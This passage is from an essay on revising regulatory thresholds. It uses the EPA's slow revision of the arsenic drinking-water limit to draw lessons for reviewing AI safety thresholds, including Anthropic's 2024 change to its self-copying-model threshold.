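- **1986:** Congress orders the EPA to set standards for 83 contaminants, including arsenic, by 1989. The agency misses the deadline for arsenic.
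- **1996:** Congress sets a new deadline of January 2001.
- **2001:** The EPA lowers the limit to 10 micrograms in January. A new administration suspends the change for review in March and confirms it in October.
- **2006:** Water systems have to meet the new limit.

The limit stayed at 50 micrograms for 59 years. As with the poverty line, people who would have borne the cost of a change resisted it. Many small water systems, especially in western states, objected that treatment would be expensive for their customers. The EPA proposed 5 micrograms in 2000 but chose 10 after comparing the costs and benefits. Unlike the poverty line, the limit eventually changed. It fell by a factor of five, and about 13 million people had been getting water above the new level.

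The arsenic case supports the claim that it matters who writes the rule. The water systems had to obey the limit but could not change it, so they could only lobby and sue, which led to delay rather than a series of convenient revisions. The case only partly supports fixing revision rules in advance, because the 1989 deadline passed without a new limit. The later deadline worked better, perhaps because Congress singled out arsenic instead of asking for dozens of standards at once.

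The 1996 law also requires the EPA to review every drinking-water standard at least once every six years. In the first review, completed in 2003, the agency chose only one rule for revision, on coliform bacteria, and it did not publish the new version until 2013. A review date for an AI threshold needs a deadline for the decision as well, because an agency can complete its reviews on schedule and still take a decade to change a rule.

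The arsenic case is well known partly because the limit took so long to revise, so it cannot show how common such delays are. The evidence of harm from arsenic was also much better than the evidence about AI. Researchers could study cancer among people in Taiwan and Chile who had drunk contaminated water for years. Even with this evidence, the old limit stayed in place for decades.

The law also requires a revised drinking-water standard to protect people's health at least as well as the old one. This stops regulators from loosening a limit for convenience, but it would also keep in place a limit that turned out to be needlessly strict. Under the same rule, Anthropic could not have turned its threshold for self-copying models into a checkpoint in 2024, even if the company was right that those abilities did not yet call for stronger safeguards. If the change had instead required outside approval,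 Anthropic could have made it by persuading the reviewer.
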